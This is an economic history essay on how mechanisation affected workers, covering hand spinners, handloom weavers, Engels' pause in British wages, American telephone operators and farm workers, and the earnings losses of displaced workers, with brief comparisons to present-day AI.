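The new mills offered too few jobs, and those jobs were in the wrong places. Women had spun in almost every part of the country, while the early mills stood beside fast rivers in areas like the Peak District. A ploughman's wife in Suffolk could not travel to work in Derbyshire each day, and her family could not easily move there because the mills wanted women and children and had little work for a ploughman. Some mill owners avoided this problem by taking in parish orphans, who had no families to bring. Later, steam engines let owners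 build mills in towns, so the work moved into a few factory districts and employed more men.

The national government did not help. In 1780 a parliamentary inquiry looked into the distress that spinning machines had caused in Lancashire, but it led to no action. More than fifty years later, under the new Poor Law, officials made half-hearted attempts to get people to move to the factory districts.

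The families who stayed put had to live on the man's wage before men's wages had risen enough to support a family, and many turned to parish relief. In an earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), Schneider points out that the losses depended on who was in the household and what other work was nearby. A widow with three daughters had far more to lose than a couple with three grown sons. He dates the damage from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, and suspects it is an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. The loss of spinning may well have started that decline, but it can hardly explain all of it, because so much else happened to women's work in the next 150 years.

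### The boom in handloom weaving

Spinning machines at first helped weavers, because yarn was suddenly cheap and plentiful and only people at handlooms could turn it into cloth. Maw (2021), in *After the great inventions*, finds that real value added in cotton spinning (roughly what buyers of yarn paid beyond the cost of the raw cotton) fell sharply from the late 1780s. Allen estimates that the number of weavers peaked at close to 250,000 around 1810–20, and that one British man in ten was weaving cotton in the early nineteenth century.

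Weavers' earnings rose too. When Arthur Young visited Manchester in 1768, a weaver and a building labourer earned about the same. From the late 1790s weavers moved ahead, and they stayed ahead for most of the next twenty years. Allen says they earned double or triple a labourer's pay in this golden age.

That multiple, double or triple, probably describes the best years and looks too high for the period as a whole. To work out a weaver's weekly income, Allen takes the price of a standard 29-yard piece of cloth, subtracts the cost of the yarn and the merchant's costs and income, and multiplies the remainder by the roughly 2.1 pieces a good weaver could make in a week. He finds that in 1800–14 a piece sold for 279 pence on average, and would have sold for 249 if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. The difference of 30 pence a piece comes to about 63 pence a week. On the figures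 Humphries and Schneider use, a man doing casual labour earned around 120 pence a week in the 1800s, so the weaver's premium was closer to half that wage.

The weavers' jobs were good ones, and a machine had created them. Someone judging mechanisation in 1805 could have cited these jobs as proof that technology creates new work, though few of them went to the women who had lost the old jobs.

### The power loom

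Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who patented a power loom in 1785, spent about £30,000 on the idea and never made it pay. William Horrocks of Stockport did better with a design he patented in 1803. It was still slow. Weavers measure speed in picks, a pick being one pass of the shuttle across the loom, and Allen gives effective speeds that allow for stoppages:

| Date | Loom | Picks per minute |
|---|---|---|
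| About 1800 | Handloom with a good weaver | 65 |
| 1803 | Horrocks's power loom | 35 |
| By about 1820 | Improved versions of it | 65 |
| 1822 | Richard Roberts's improvements | 76 |
| 1836 | Power looms then in use | 100 |
| 1842 | Kenworthy and Bullough's improvements | 130 |
| 1860 | Power looms then in use | 200 |

A machine at half the speed of a man could compete for three reasons. The mill ran 12 to 14 hours a day, while the weaver at home worked about nine and a half. The mill employed women, whom it paid less than a handloom weaver earned. The dressing machine, a second invention of 1803, stiffened the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, which saved so much time that one woman with an assistant could mind two looms. At 35 picks a minute each, two looms together made 70, slightly more than the man's 65.

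Even so, the power loom barely paid, and only because weavers were expensive. Allen calculates that at the cloth prices of 1800–14, a mill with dressing machines needed looms running at 36 to 38 picks a minute to earn an ordinary return of 10 to 15 percent, very close to the speed Horrocks had achieved. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute. Power looms took nearly twenty more years to reach that speed, through improvements people made while running them commercially.

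Allen concludes that without the boom the power loom might never have been invented. His figures don't quite establish that, because a patient investor might have paid for a faster loom, or engineers might have borrowed better parts from other industries. But they are good evidence that high pay hastened the machine's development. Ulster's linen industry provides some independent evidence. Cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Yet in the 1840s, when they had already ruined the cotton weavers across the Irish Sea, Ulster's linen was still woven by hand, because a weaver there cost only a shilling (12 pence) a day. After the Famine killed or drove away much of the workforce, wages rose and manufacturers adopted power looms. The Famine changed much else in Ireland, but a writer on the linen trade in 1862 also attributed the switch to higher wages.

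### Why pay fell before numbers did

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, before their numbers fell. Merchants paid them by the piece, so when power looms brought down the price of cloth, merchants offered less for weaving it, and every weaver making that kind of cloth took a pay cut at once. One would expect factory workers to lose jobs first, since a mill that loses orders lays some people off and the rest keep their wages.

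Allen's break-even speeds also suggest why the collapse came when it did. As long as looms ran at fewer than 64 picks a minute, a weaver could compete with the mills by accepting a labourer's wage. Once looms passed that speed, around 1820, he could compete only by earning less than a labourer. The calculation uses prices from 1800–14, so it fits the 1820s only roughly, but the order of events makes sense.

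In the early years, weavers had no reason to leave the trade, since even their reduced income was better than a labourer's. By the time this was no longer true, many had spent decades at a skill that was useless in any other job. The mills preferred women, and builders hiring labourers were unlikely to pick a fifty-year-old weaver first. Working at home also had attractions that a wage doesn't measure, such as taking Monday off as well as Sunday, which is why Allen assumes a five-day week.

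The mills could not take over the whole trade at once either. Early power looms could weave only coarse cloth. They could not weave medium grades until about 1820, and the finest took longer. Low pay probably also slowed the change, as it did in Ulster, because mills saved little by replacing weavers they paid so little.

By the mid-nineteenth century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver, whose pay had fallen to bare subsistence. The comparison excludes weavers who had left for better work, so the typical weaver of 1815 may have fared better than these figures suggest. Allen thinks the ruin of handloom weaving and other hand trades lies behind the whole dispute about living standards in these years, including Engels' pause.

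### What the buyers of cloth gained

The weavers lost income partly because other people paid less for cloth, and Allen's figures let us compare one part of that loss directly with what buyers saved. A good weaver made about 106 pieces a year. When his earnings fell to a labourer's level, he lost roughly £13 a year and the price of each piece fell by 30 pence. If 106 families each bought one piece a year, together they saved what he lost.

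To that extent the change was a transfer from weavers to buyers. It did not make the country richer, and under the compensation test buyers would have had nothing left after making up the weavers' losses. The real gain came from saving labour. The mills made more cloth with fewer hours of work, which in principle freed people to do something else. When a weaver stayed at his loom for twenty years on falling pay, the gain from his doing other work was delayed.

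There was also a limit to how much power weaving could lower the price of cloth. A piece cost 279 pence in 1800–14, of which about 189 went on yarn. Even if weaving had been free and the merchant had worked for nothing, the price would have fallen by only about a third. Any larger saving had to come from cheaper yarn or raw cotton. Maw finds that the value added in spinning fell sharply again in the 1820s, so buyers were still gaining from the machines that had put the spinners out of work.

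These calculations cover one standard kind of cloth and a good weaver who worked full time, but many weavers were slower or worked only part of the week. A full account would need the amount of cloth that British households bought, excluding the large quantity exported, and the lifetime incomes of weavers' families, including what their children earned in the mills. The buyers' total gain was very probably larger than the weavers' loss, because power looms kept getting faster for decades after the hand trade had shrunk. But nobody has the figures to work out how much larger it was, or how long it took to exceed the loss.

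The power loom's inventor, Edmund Cartwright, did receive compensation. Parliament awarded him £10,000 in 1809 after he complained that other manufacturers had infringed his patents.

### Has technology ever caused lasting mass unemployment?

Many economists doubt that it has. Schneider names Mokyr among them, and Mokyr and colleagues rejected the idea for the Industrial Revolution in particular in their 2015 survey. The spinners are a much better counterexample than the weavers, most of whom kept working but became poor. About 700,000 people worked as spinners. Nearly all of that work disappeared, and women in much of the country were still short of work in the 1830s, half a century after the losses began.

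Not all of these women were unemployed in the modern sense. Most had pieced together a living from several kinds of work, and losing one of them left many with a few months of farm work and nothing for the rest of the year. A modern statistician would count some of them as unemployed and more of them as underemployed. Someone could use that distinction to defend the word "never", but technology still hurt these women, even though they hadn't had full-time jobs to lose.

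The fall in women's relative pay fits a shortage of jobs much better than the explanation that women left paid work because they preferred to look after their homes. If that preference had been the main reason, women workers should have become scarcer and their pay should have risen. Instead, spinners' pay fell by half relative to men's between the 1770s and the 1800s. Pay for women's casual work in general fell from about 50 percent of men's to 41 percent, according to Humphries and Schneider. The decline in farm work must also have contributed to the fall in pay.

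So the strong claim is wrong, or at least those who make it now have to prove it. The weaker claim, that technology has not so far caused permanent unemployment across a whole economy, still stands. It is reassuring about economies, but much less so about individual workers whose trades were destroyed, such as a woman who was thirty in 1790.

The best reply is that hand spinning was highly unusual. Few technologies have affected an occupation that employed 8 percent of a country's population, and few have raised output per worker a hundredfold in seventy years. Schneider accepts much of this, including that most new technologies have not caused disruption on this scale, but he and Jonathan Jayes are finding other cases in their current work, some with long-term unemployment. In a 2023 paper with Vipond, Schneider also suggests that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent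 for changes as large as those now expected.

One unusual case can refute a claim that something never happens, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens, and an optimist can reasonably treat the hand spinners as a bad outcome that most technologies avoid. But an optimist who counts the gains from mechanized spinning also has to count the spinners' losses. The hundredfold rise in output that made their case so unusually bad also made yarn cheap, and cheap yarn is one of the standard examples of how technology made people better off.

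## Engels' pause, when output rose faster than workers' purchasing power

By most estimates, pay also hardly improved for decades among the majority of British workers, who neither spun nor wove. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, by his estimates, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage rose 123 percent.

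He also breaks the growth of output per worker into its sources. All figures are percent a year:

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 | 1860–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| From capital per worker | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| From land per worker | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| From technical progress | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Real wage | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.61 |

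"Technical progress" here means total factor productivity, the growth that more capital and land per worker do not explain. The worst period was 1800–1830, when output per worker grew by about a fifth and real wages did not grow. Before 1800, wages slightly outpaced output, though both rose slowly.

Allen finds that much of the extra output went to owners of capital. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, and did not fully recover until around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20. Allen calculated most of these profits by subtracting wages and land rents from national income, so any error in his figures for wages or national income also makes his profit figures wrong.

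### How a shortage of capital could hold wages down

Economists of Engels' day also expected wages to stagnate. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo thought any rise in pay would lead workers to have more children, who would then compete for work. Karl Marx thought machines would keep reducing the demand for labour. In 1954 the economist Arthur Lewis proposed a third explanation, in which surplus farm workers keep industrial wages low until industry has hired them all. Allen thinks Lewis's explanation fits Britain badly. Only 36 percent of Britain's workforce was in farming in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 percent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were already among the highest in the world.

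His own explanation is that new technology made capital scarce. He starts from a standard growth model, in which output depends on three inputs:

Y = f(AL, K, T)

Here Y is national output, L the number of workers, K the stock of capital and T the land. A measures how much work each worker can do with the technology of the time. If A rises by 10 percent, 100 workers do the work of 110, and they need buildings and equipment for 110.

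The effect on wages then depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily employers can use one in place of the other. At an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent change in their relative price changes the ratio in which employers use them by 10 percent; at Allen's estimate of 0.2, the ratio changes by only 2 percent. He gives two reasons for the low figure. Much investment went into housing and other town building, which new urban workers needed whatever the price, and outside a few industries there was only one practical way to do a job. In the 1760s, for example, well-paid English weavers and poorly paid Indian ones used much the same kind of loom.

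An invented economy with no land shows how much the elasticity matters. Workers start with two-thirds of the income, and technology makes each of them 10 percent more effective:

| | Elasticity 1, capital unchanged | Elasticity 0.2, capital unchanged | Elasticity 0.2, capital also up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +6.6% | +6.1% | +10% |
| Labour share | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| Wage | +6.6% | −8.1% | +10% |
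| Owners' income | +6.6% | +35% | +10% |

In the middle column, workers are more productive but are paid less. Capital is now scarce relative to the work they can do, so its owners can charge much more for it. Once the capital stock also grows, the wage rises by the full 10 percent.

The extra capital has to come from somebody's savings. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so in the model all saving comes from owners, who save about 20 percent of profits and 14 percent of rents:

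investment = (0.196 × capital's share + 0.138 × land's share) × Y

Moving 10 percent of national income from wages to profits raises investment by about 2 percent of national income. Allen argues that this extra investment ended the pause. From 1801, growth in labour-augmenting technology (A) jumped from 0.4 to 1.3 percent a year, and capital fell behind effective labour. Profits rose, and owners invested part of them. Investment grew from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s, and by mid-century capital was growing as fast as effective labour. From then on, wages rose with productivity.

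The model follows the real course of wages closely, partly because Allen chose values of A that would give the right output and set the other parameters to fit income shares in 1770 and 1860. The real tests are the timing of the changes between those years and the course of events after 1860. The model gets the timing right, and it gets the broad pattern after 1860 right, but with larger errors.

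Allen then used his model to simulate the period with individual causes removed. Without faster productivity growth, the economy didn't grow and inequality didn't rise. Without population growth, wages kept up with output because owners no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But population grew about as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone can't explain the pause. In his model, the pause occurred only when technology and population both grew rapidly and there was too little capital for both.

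He goes further and argues that industrialising required the pause, because if wages had risen with productivity in those decades, owners would have saved too little to pay for the new methods. This conclusion depends on two assumptions of the model, that better-paid workers would still have saved nothing and that nobody abroad would have lent the money. It also depends on profits having grown at the expense of wages, which later research has put in doubt.

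### A smaller gap in newer data

Allen had relied on estimates of economic growth that Nicholas Crafts helped to produce. Crafts revisits the question with better data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020, published in a journal in 2022). He first corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, which should have been 39 percent by Allen's own method, not 46 percent. Allen's figure of 12 percent for wage growth comes from Charles Feinstein's index, but his graphs and model use a revised version of the index that gives 18 percent.

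Crafts then uses national income estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015, and keeps Allen's wage index. With 1770 set at 100, he gets:

| Year | Output per worker | Pay, adjusted for the prices of British output | Pay, adjusted for living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1780 | 104.0 | 97.0 | 105.2 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 104.2 | 109.3 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 112.2 | 111.6 |
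| 1830 | 124.7 | 124.3 | 114.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 139.8 | 127.1 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 165.3 | 148.9 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 167.1 | 154.7 |

In the half century to 1820, output per worker rose 15.9 percent and workers' purchasing power rose 11.6 percent. The gap widened over the next twenty years but had nearly closed by 1850. The biggest change from Allen's account is in output growth, which he put at 0.63 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. The newer estimate is 0.31 percent, so about half of the growth that seemed to have bypassed workers in those decades did not happen.

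The newer figures also show little improvement in living standards. Over a forty-year working life from 1780 to 1820, average purchasing power rose by 6 percent.

### Consumption wages and product wages

The last two columns of the table divide the same money wages by different prices. The consumption wage uses the cost of living and measures what workers can buy. The product wage uses the prices of what the country produces and measures what labour costs employers relative to the goods they sell. We need the product wage to tell whether income has moved from labour to capital.

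Suppose a mill worker earns 60 pence a week weaving 100 yards of cloth, which sells for 100 pence. (The example ignores the cost of yarn.) She spends 45 pence on food and rent and 15 on cloth. A new machine doubles her output, and the price of cloth halves. The mill still takes in 100 pence a week and pays her 60.

Her product wage has doubled, because 60 pence is now worth 120 yards of cloth instead of 60. That matches the rise in her output, and her share of the mill's income is still 60 percent. But food and rent cost what they did before. Her old weekly shopping now costs 52.5 pence, so her purchasing power has risen by only 14 percent. Her employer's money income hasn't changed either. Most of the gain went to the people who buy cloth, and in Britain's case many of them lived abroad.

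The simple formula for average pay, labour share times output per worker, therefore needs a third term:

consumption wage = labour share × output per worker × (price of output ÷ cost of living)

Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 43.9 percent, while the purchasing power of wages rose 27.1 percent. On the figures in Crafts's table, about three-quarters of the gap came from consumer prices rising relative to output prices, and a quarter from a fall in labour's share of income. Trade statistics fit this explanation. British exports such as cotton cloth became so cheap that a given quantity of exports bought little more than half as many imports in 1840 as in 1801.

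With product wages, the history of income shares changes a great deal. These are percentages of national income:

| Year | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Capital, Allen | Capital, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 1820 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 35.9 | 25.2 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 28.3 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 31.3 |

The two series agree in 1800 because Crafts took Allen's figure for that year as his starting point. After that, labour's share falls by 11 points in Allen's series and rises by 4 in Crafts's. Profits still grow in Crafts's series, from 17.2 percent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but the gain comes from landowners, whose share drops from 21.8 percent to 8.5 percent. Labour's share did dip between 1770 and 1800, so if there was an Engels' pause in income shares, Crafts would put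 it in the late eighteenth century, before steam power mattered much.

The choice of prices can't fully explain the disagreement, though. Allen also calculated labour's share from money wages and money national income, which avoids the problem, and still found a fall from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. The rest of the difference must come mainly from the newer estimates of national income. The small rise in Crafts's series is weak evidence that labour's share grew. His figure jumps to 65.3 percent in 1850 and is back at 60.2 percent ten years later, which suggests errors of several points, so the data can't support much more than the claim that the share stayed about the same.

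If the newer shares are right, they also weaken the case for Allen's model. Allen derived the low elasticity of substitution from the change in income shares between 1770 and 1860, and the same method would give a different answer if labour's share had not fallen. With his own shares, the savings equation implies that investment rose by about 3 percent of national income over that period, but with Crafts's shares it implies about 1 percent, because landowners had been saving part of the income they lost. The actual rise between 1760 and the 1850s was about 4 percent. The equation's saving rates come from Allen's shares and would need to be re-estimated, but on these numbers a surge in profits at workers' expense no longer explains how Britain paid for its factories and towns.

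### Higher estimates of wages

Crafts kept a fairly pessimistic wage series. Others have found faster growth, and the range is wide for something as basic as what British workers could buy:

| Growth, 1780–1840 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12 |
| Real wage, Allen's revision | 18 |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5 |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38 |

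Clark (2010), in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, concludes that real wages grew faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution. He also concludes that, until recently, unskilled workers gained more from modern growth than any other group. If he is right, there was no pause, and premise 2 (that most people were better off) was true from the start.

Clark's estimates of real wages grow faster than Feinstein's mainly because he uses a different index of living costs. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen built a new index from what he judged to be the best parts of both, and it was much closer to Feinstein's. Clark's case against a pause also depends on slow growth in output. In an earlier version of his estimates, output per person rose only 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, compared with the 73 percent that Crafts had found. Allen objects that the lower figure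 depends on a high estimate of income in 1801, which Clark supports with rents on newly let property. New tenants paid more than existing ones during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars, so those rents overstate the average. This seems a good objection. Allen still finds a pause when he uses Clark's wage figures, though a smaller one.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, raise a more basic problem. Most long-run wage series record men's daily earnings, which historians have usually multiplied by 250 to estimate annual income, without knowing whether the men worked that many days. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected records of 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, and added an estimate for the board and lodging that usually came with the job. In their series, labour's share of income falls below 60 percent early in industrialisation and recovers to 65 percent by the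 end. They call this a more nuanced version of Engels' pause.

Humphries and Weisdorf's evidence also has gaps. Only 14 percent of the payments come from the north, where most of the new industry was, and the value of board and lodging is calculated rather than recorded. Much of the rise in income also came from working more days. By comparing yearly with daily pay, they estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. A man who earns a third more by giving up most of his days off is better off by less than a third, and perhaps not at all.

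The series also covers only men. If a labourer's wife lost her spinning income and nobody in the family found other work, a 35 percent rise in his pay would leave the family about as well off as it had been in the 1770s.

### War, grain tariffs and population

Some of the stagnation may have had little to do with machines. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and war and bad harvests made food expensive. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept prices high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Allen leaves all this out of his model, and suggests that because the model works without the Corn Laws, they may have been incidental. That inference is weak because a model with adjustable parameters can fit the facts while leaving out a real cause. Most of the shortfall in purchasing power after 1770 also came from higher prices, which a war or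 a tariff would be expected to cause.

Food prices mattered in bad years. When grain prices spiked in 1800, real earnings were 18 percent below their 1780 level, although the five-year average around 1800 was slightly above it. The whole pause is harder to attribute to food prices. The consumption wage rose by 17 percent between 1840 and 1850, the decade in which the Corn Laws were repealed, but the product wage rose just as much, so something besides cheaper food was raising pay.

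Population growth is probably a larger part of the explanation. It sped up from about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent over the next fifty years, as people married earlier and fewer died of smallpox and other epidemic diseases. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimate that England's population could grow by about 0.4 percent a year before 1760, and 1.5 percent after it, without pushing real wages down. In their simulation without the changes in births and deaths, real wages grow by 1.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with an actual 0.15 percent, and end up almost twice as high.

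This result points in the same direction as Allen's simulation, which is some reason to believe it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Crafts and Mills estimate that after 1760 each extra 1 percent of population lowered wages by about 1.1 percent. The standard error is 2.3, about twice the estimate, so the data are consistent with no effect.

They also compare counties, and find that between 1770 and 1840 the population of industrial Lancashire rose by about 370 percent while real wages there rose 23 percent. In rural Dorset, the population rose by only 80 percent and real wages fell by 25 percent. The wage figures are rough estimates for farm labourers, adjusted with a national price index. Still, wages rose in the county with factories despite its much faster population growth, which is hard to explain if machines generally held wages down.

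The effect of technology on wages is the difference between what workers earned and what they would have earned without the new machines. On Crafts and Mills' account, population growth would have made wages collapse without the machines, so workers benefited from them immediately. Even so, workers in 1840 could buy only a little more than workers in 1780, and people who lived through those decades had reason to be disappointed. The account assumes that the machines did not themselves cause the population boom. The fall in deaths was probably independent of them, but historians still disagree about whether the earlier marriages were. Part of the slow growth in wages also resulted from a large gain in welfare, because more children survived smallpox and grew up to compete for work.

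### A slow rise and a doubtful shift to profits

The best-supported finding is that living standards rose slowly. Even Clark's estimate of 46.5 percent over sixty years comes to 0.6 percent a year. Humphries and Weisdorf's comes to 0.5 percent and Feinstein's to 0.2. Allen's figures show real wages growing by 1.3 percent a year between 1840 and 1900, so in every series workers gained less than half as fast before 1840 as they did afterward.

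It is less certain that wages fell behind output. Wages grew more slowly than output in Feinstein's and Allen's figures, roughly kept pace in Humphries and Weisdorf's, and grew faster in Clark's. Feinstein's approach still has the most support among economic historians, so a moderate gap is the best guess.

The large shift of income from labour to capital has the weakest support. Replacing Feinstein's wages with Clark's or Humphries and Weisdorf's would make labour's share higher still by mid-century. Allen later re-estimated income shares from tables from the period that listed the social classes and their incomes. Crafts reports that these estimates put labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846, while capital's share rose and land's fell.

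Engels' pause supports part of the pessimists' case about AI. Between 1790 and 1830, the forty years that Irwin and colleagues cite as a warning, output per worker rose 20 percent in Crafts's data, while workers' purchasing power rose about 5 percent. This is a precedent for forty years of almost no improvement in average pay, but not for forty years of falling pay, although handloom weavers and many women who had lived by spinning did suffer something like that. The episode is also a poor precedent for machines moving income from workers to owners across a whole economy, and Crafts tells economists who want one to look elsewhere.

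Labour may have kept its share of national income because most jobs had hardly changed, so optimists can't take much comfort from it. The British economy of those years had little automation to absorb. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830 on Crafts's main estimates. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of workers.

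## How long adjustment took and what it cost

On Allen's figures, British real wages did not grow for about thirty years after 1800. That is one measure of how long people waited to gain from new machines, but it describes only average pay. When people say that a "transition" took a certain time, they may mean any of four durations, which can differ by decades even for the same technology:

| Duration | From | To | Historical value |
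|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the technology | First use | Nearly universal use | Almost 60 years for dial telephones in AT&T's network |
| Decline of the occupation | High employment | A small remnant | 70 years for American farm work to go from 41 to 4 percent of workers |
| Recovery of the displaced person | Loss of the job | The pay that person would otherwise have had | Incomplete after four years, and perhaps never complete, for long-serving Pennsylvania workers of the 1980s |
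| Recovery of the average wage | Wages stop growing | Wages grow again | About 30 years in Britain, 1800–1830 |

Only the last two are adjustment periods, meaning the time between a technology's first harm to a group and that group's recovery, but the first two are often quoted as if they were too. For example, the Center for Retirement Research's *Is This Time Different?* describes "painful short-term transitions" for workers, then reassures readers that new technology takes decades to adopt fully. Slow adoption helps only the workers whose employers adopt late.

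### Telephone operators

In 1920, most Americans who wanted to make a local call had to ask an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2 percent of working women in the United States were operators. Most stayed only a few years, so about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 held the job at some point. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the network, had dials on 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but did not finish the conversion until 1978.

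Within a town, however, the change took minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dials in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used this uneven timing to measure how the switch affected women's work. They compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched before 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. AT&T tended to switch larger cities first because manual switchboards worked poorly in large networks, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population.

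To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next. They used family trees that genealogists had put online, because most women changed their names when they married and were hard to follow through census records alone. They also traced working women of similar age and family status from the same neighbourhoods, to allow for local conditions.

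Telephone operators whose city switched to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census. Most operators would have left within ten years anyway, so this cut the number who stayed by about a third. Women over 25 did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, about 10 percent more had moved to a lower-paying occupation than would have without the switch. Their occupations typically paid 5 to 6 percent less than those of operators in cities that had not switched.

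The actual pay losses may have been larger. Feigenbaum and Gross had no earnings records for individual women, so they used what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940. That misses the losses of women who took junior positions in their new trades or spent months without work. They cite a government survey of 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs. A year later 51 had work, but many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time and then earned less. The censuses also cannot show when a woman recovered, because the ten years between them include time before the switch.

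Girls who reached working age after the switch did much better. The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers. Those aged 21 to 25 ended up in occupations that paid about as well as before, and those aged 16 to 20 in occupations that paid about 2 percent less.

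The evidence on employment is imprecise. The switch to dial removed operator jobs held by 0.66 percent of young women in these cities, and the best estimate is that young women's total employment rose by 0.03 percentage points. But by the usual statistical standard, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of the full 0.66 points. Employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, presumably because few other employers there were hiring. The young women who found other work were white, at a time when many employers, including AT&T, would not hire Black women for such jobs.

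### Leaving the farm

Farming employed a far larger share of Americans than telephone exchanges did. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, citing official figures, puts farming's share of the workforce at 41 percent in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 2 percent in 2000. Tractors and other machines caused much of the decline, along with better seeds and fertiliser.

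The fall from 16 to 4 percent took only 25 years, and workers did well during it. The typical family's income, after inflation, roughly doubled between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. The economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured how fast the mix of American occupations changed in each period since 1880, and found that it changed least between 1990 and 2017, when pay grew much more slowly. So rapid change in jobs does not by itself hold wages down. The fall is one of the optimist's best cases because it involved a huge occupation and a modern economy.

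The decline of farm work hurt less than it might have, partly because an occupation can shrink a good deal without anyone losing a job. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across ages, one in forty of the original workers retires each year, so 62.5 percent retire within 25 years. Between 1945 and 1970, farming's share of jobs fell by three-quarters while the total workforce grew by about half, so the number of farm workers fell by roughly 60 percent. Retirement could have accounted for nearly all of that drop if no young people had taken up farming. Some did, so many workers must have left in mid-career, but a large part of the decline came from farmers' children choosing other work.

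Telephone operators in a town that had just switched to automatic exchanges had no such protection. The same arithmetic suggests a rough test for any technology. An occupation that shrinks by less than about 2.5 percent a year can shrink mostly through retirement and reduced hiring, but a much faster decline will force people out of their jobs.

The national figures also don't show how badly some groups were hurt. Machines picked very little of the South's cotton in the late 1940s and nearly all of it by about 1970. Sharecroppers, many of them Black, lived on land they did not own, so they could lose their homes along with their work. Historians disagree about how many sharecroppers the machines pushed out and how many had already left for better wages in the cities. Those earlier departures would have given landowners a reason to buy the machines.

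### What a lost job costs

For recent decades, economists can follow individual workers' pay for years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years at one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986. Those who left while their firm was making large job cuts went on to earn about 25 percent less per year than they otherwise would have. Their pay began to fall before they left, and even those who found jobs at similar firms had large losses.

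Jacobson and colleagues describe the losses as apparently permanent, but their records end in 1986, at most six years after a worker left. They also counted only people who earned something every year, which leaves out those who never found work again, as well as those who retired or moved away and may have been fine.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had held their jobs for at least three years and whose employers had cut at least 30 percent of their workforce. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years' pay over the next twenty years. When unemployment was above 8 percent, the average loss was 2.8 years' pay. These figures are present values at 5 percent interest, so a lump sum of 1.4 years' pay, invested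 at 5 percent on the day of the layoff, would have just covered the average loss when unemployment was below 6 percent.

American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, such layoffs cause little hardship. The large losses fall on people who had held a job for years.

Neither study is specifically about technology, since firms also lay off workers because of recessions or foreign competition. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss, which is different from causing 45 percent of layoffs. They used online job advertisements to measure how quickly each occupation had come to require computer and software skills, and found that people laid off from the fastest-changing occupations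 lost the most pay. Many no longer had the skills for new jobs in their old occupation, so they moved to lower-paying occupations that could use the skills they had.

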